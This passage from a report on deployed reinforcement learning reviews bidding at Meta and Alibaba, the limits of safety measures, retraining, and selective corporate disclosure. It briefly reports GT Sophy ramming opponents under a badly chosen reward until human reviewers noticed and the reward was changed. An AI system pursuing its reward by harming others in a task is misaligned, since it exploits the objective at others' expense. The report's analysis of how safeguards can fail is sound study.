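The live gain was 0.17% (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.30%), about a third of the simulated gain, but Meta probably made up the performance lost to exploration quickly. If the noise affected 5% of traffic, it lowered total performance by 0.025% for two weeks, a loss that a 0.17% gain would offset in about two days. Offsetting the loss from exploration on all traffic would have taken about six weeks. Neither estimate includes the engineers' time.

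Korenkevych and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions limited the gain. The new policy can express only strategies that the old rule could, and offline training is reliable only while the new policy stays close to the old one. Deploying the neural network might have produced a larger gain, but it would have required new infrastructure, and advertisers want to understand a program that spends their money.

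### Competing bidders at Alibaba

In Alibaba's bidder for search advertisements, the learned policy chooses one setting each hour, and a conventional bidding model uses that setting to calculate every bid. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018) explain why they chose hourly decisions in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*. The number of clicks on an ad from second to second follows no pattern that repeats the next day, but the hourly totals rise and fall in much the same way, so a policy trained on Monday's hourly totals can work on Tuesday.

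Alibaba first tested the policy on ten advertisers that bid on different keywords, and later on a thousand that competed with one another. It also tested a version in which each advertiser's reward included everyone's purchases. The table uses Rawat's summary, which compares each version with fixed keyword bids.

| Test | Purchases per unit of cost | Clicks that led to a purchase | Price per click |
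|---|---|---|---|
| 10 advertisers, separate rewards | +35.0% | +23.1% | −5.2% |
| 1,000 advertisers, separate rewards | +6.3% | +3.1% | −3.4% |
| 1,000 advertisers, shared reward | +13.0% | +12.6% | −0.7% |

The gain fell from 35% to 6% when the advertisers competed. Rawat attributes this to independent bidders driving up each other's costs. The price per click doesn't support this, since it fell more with separate rewards than with a shared one. Nearly all the benefit of the shared reward came from clicks that were more likely to lead to a purchase. Competing bidders may have chased the same shoppers at the same hours and won less useful clicks.

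The two tests used different advertisers, and Rawat gives a single date for the larger test, so competition may not explain the whole fall. The comparison between separate and shared rewards is fairer because both used a thousand competing advertisers. With a shared reward, though, the policy may reduce one advertiser's sales to increase another's, so the average gain of 13% doesn't mean that every advertiser benefited.

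A small pilot can therefore greatly overstate the gain from a full rollout, even if the pilot is live and well controlled. The same error could affect Meta's tests if campaigns with the old and new numbers competed in the same auctions.

### Safety measures and what they miss

Limiting the learner's actions is the simplest protection, and it works when engineers can name the bad actions in advance. The ETA factory's mask prevented the policy from stopping a power unit too soon. But a mask checks one action at a time. Each switch of the storage tank was allowed, so the ETA policy could still switch it back and forth constantly. Notifications carry a similar risk, because each message may be acceptable by itself, but the tenth in a day may make someone turn them all off.

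Some constraints limit an action's predicted consequences and include a safety margin. BCOOLER rejected any action whose predicted sensor readings came within one standard deviation of a limit. If the prediction errors followed a normal distribution, an action that barely passed this test would still break the limit about 16% of the time. A margin based on differences between networks' predictions also misses errors that all the networks share. If a thermometer reads too low, all ten networks learn from the same wrong readings and make similar predictions.

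Conservative training, which Meta used for bidding, keeps a policy close to the recorded behaviour. It does not detect when conditions have changed since the records were made and familiar actions have become bad ones. A strong penalty for departing from recorded behaviour can also prevent any improvement, as Meta found in simulation.

None of these measures corrects a badly chosen reward, but human review sometimes can. A week before GT Sophy's first contest, testers noticed that it was ramming opponents, and the engineers changed the reward in time. At Google's data centres, staff decided whether to apply the first cooling program's recommendations. People can review a chip layout or a cooling setting, but not the matches that DiDi makes every two seconds. They may also approve a setting that looks normal but causes trouble hours later.

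A fallback controller takes over after something has gone wrong, so it needs a clear trigger and enough time to act. The ETA network's rules took over only when the buffer tank's temperature left a 40 °C range, and the supply could be several degrees too cold without triggering them. In the simulated turbine that Siemens researchers used to study safe exploration, damage could already be unavoidable while the reward was still high, and switching to the old controller would then be too late.

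A policy that respects every limit but does slightly worse than the old method won't trigger any of these safeguards. The company would notice only if it kept comparing the two in live use. DiDi could no longer do this in the city where it had completely replaced its old matching method, and Alibaba had the same difficulty once too few products remained on its old inventory methods.

### Retraining and redesign

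Companies retrain at different intervals. Facebook retrained its notification policy daily, Uber retrains its matching network weekly, and Alibaba aims to retrain its inventory policy every six weeks. Retraining updates a policy's parameters but keeps the same inputs, actions and reward. Gazi and colleagues argue that systems that interact with people also need to be redesigned repeatedly, because the people, the technology and the available actions all change.

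HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk more. Researchers have deployed it four times, first with inactive adults in the American Midwest, then twice with people who had high blood pressure in the Northwest, and then with people who had obesity in the Southwest. A policy that suited the first group wouldn't necessarily suit the others. Each person also provides little data and may delete the app if it sends too many badly timed suggestions.

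One remedy is to pool data from all users, which makes the program learn faster but treat people more alike. Pooling complicates the later analysis because one person's results affect the messages that others receive, so statistical methods that assume people are independent are no longer valid.

Helping current users also conflicts with learning for the next version. If a program quickly stops sending a message that seems ineffective, current users benefit, but researchers learn little about whether that message would help a different group. In clinical trials, researchers often have to settle the whole learning procedure in advance, so they can't correct a poor design until the next deployment.

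Gazi and colleagues suggest updating a simulator with data from each deployment and using it to choose the next algorithm. This could save a lot of trial and error, but records from one group may not cover the situations the next group faces, the same problem that made the estimates fail in Rawat's shop. Gazi and colleagues also note that researchers have little systematic understanding of how well such methods work when the population changes.

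GT Sophy went through a process similar to that of HeartSteps, a health study. Sony AI had to change the inputs before one policy could drive hundreds of cars, and training the original policy more would not have been enough. A budget that covers only the first deployment will probably be too small.

### What companies disclose

Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the companies that built them. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Back (2021) asked why RL had succeeded in cooling at Google and in share trading at JP Morgan. Both companies were reluctant to say more in interviews than they had already disclosed, so the study relies on papers, blog posts, news articles and published interviews.

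JP Morgan's LOXM, announced in 2017, splits large share orders into smaller ones. The bank trained it in a market simulator built from billions of past trades. The bank says LOXM saves a significant amount and far outperforms both manual trading and older automated methods.

Back concludes that RL works best when engineers can simulate the task, express the goal exactly as a reward and enforce safety limits. The simulation condition fits Loon, Swift and Amazon, but it fits Lyft and BCOOLER less well because both learned from live data. The evidence that Google meets it is also weak. Back assumes that the company trained its policy in a simulator based on an earlier model of its data centres, but Google never disclosed this. The 40% saving that Back credits to deep RL came from the 2016 program, which used supervised prediction.

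Back looked for evidence on all nine challenges that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed in 2019, and found material on only four. The public sources did not cover delays or explanations, for example. Google and JP Morgan may have solved those problems, avoided them or not written about them.

Selective publication can also exaggerate the size of a gain. Suppose many companies test RL policies with a true gain of 0.05%, and each test has a standard error of 0.06 percentage points, similar to Meta's. About 13% of the tests will show a statistically significant improvement. If companies publish only those, the average published gain will be about 0.15%, three times the true value, even if every company reports its result honestly.

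A second test gives some protection against a lucky first result. After launching its new bidding numbers, Meta compared them with the old ones again and measured a gain of 0.16%. If luck had produced the first result, the second would probably have been smaller. Few other companies report a repeat measurement.

The clearest unfavourable results come from people with no product to sell. One university group published the comparison that the ETA policy lost, and another published tests in which AlphaChip often did worse than older methods. Google declined to publish an earlier critique of AlphaChip by its own researchers, although it cited the quality of the experiments as the reason.

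Some companies have published their setbacks. DiDi reported losses in its smaller cities, Sony AI described losing its first team contest, and BCOOLER's engineers listed months of faults and corrections. Companies have a motive to overstate gains but little reason to invent difficulties, so their accounts of setbacks are probably more reliable than the percentage gains they report.
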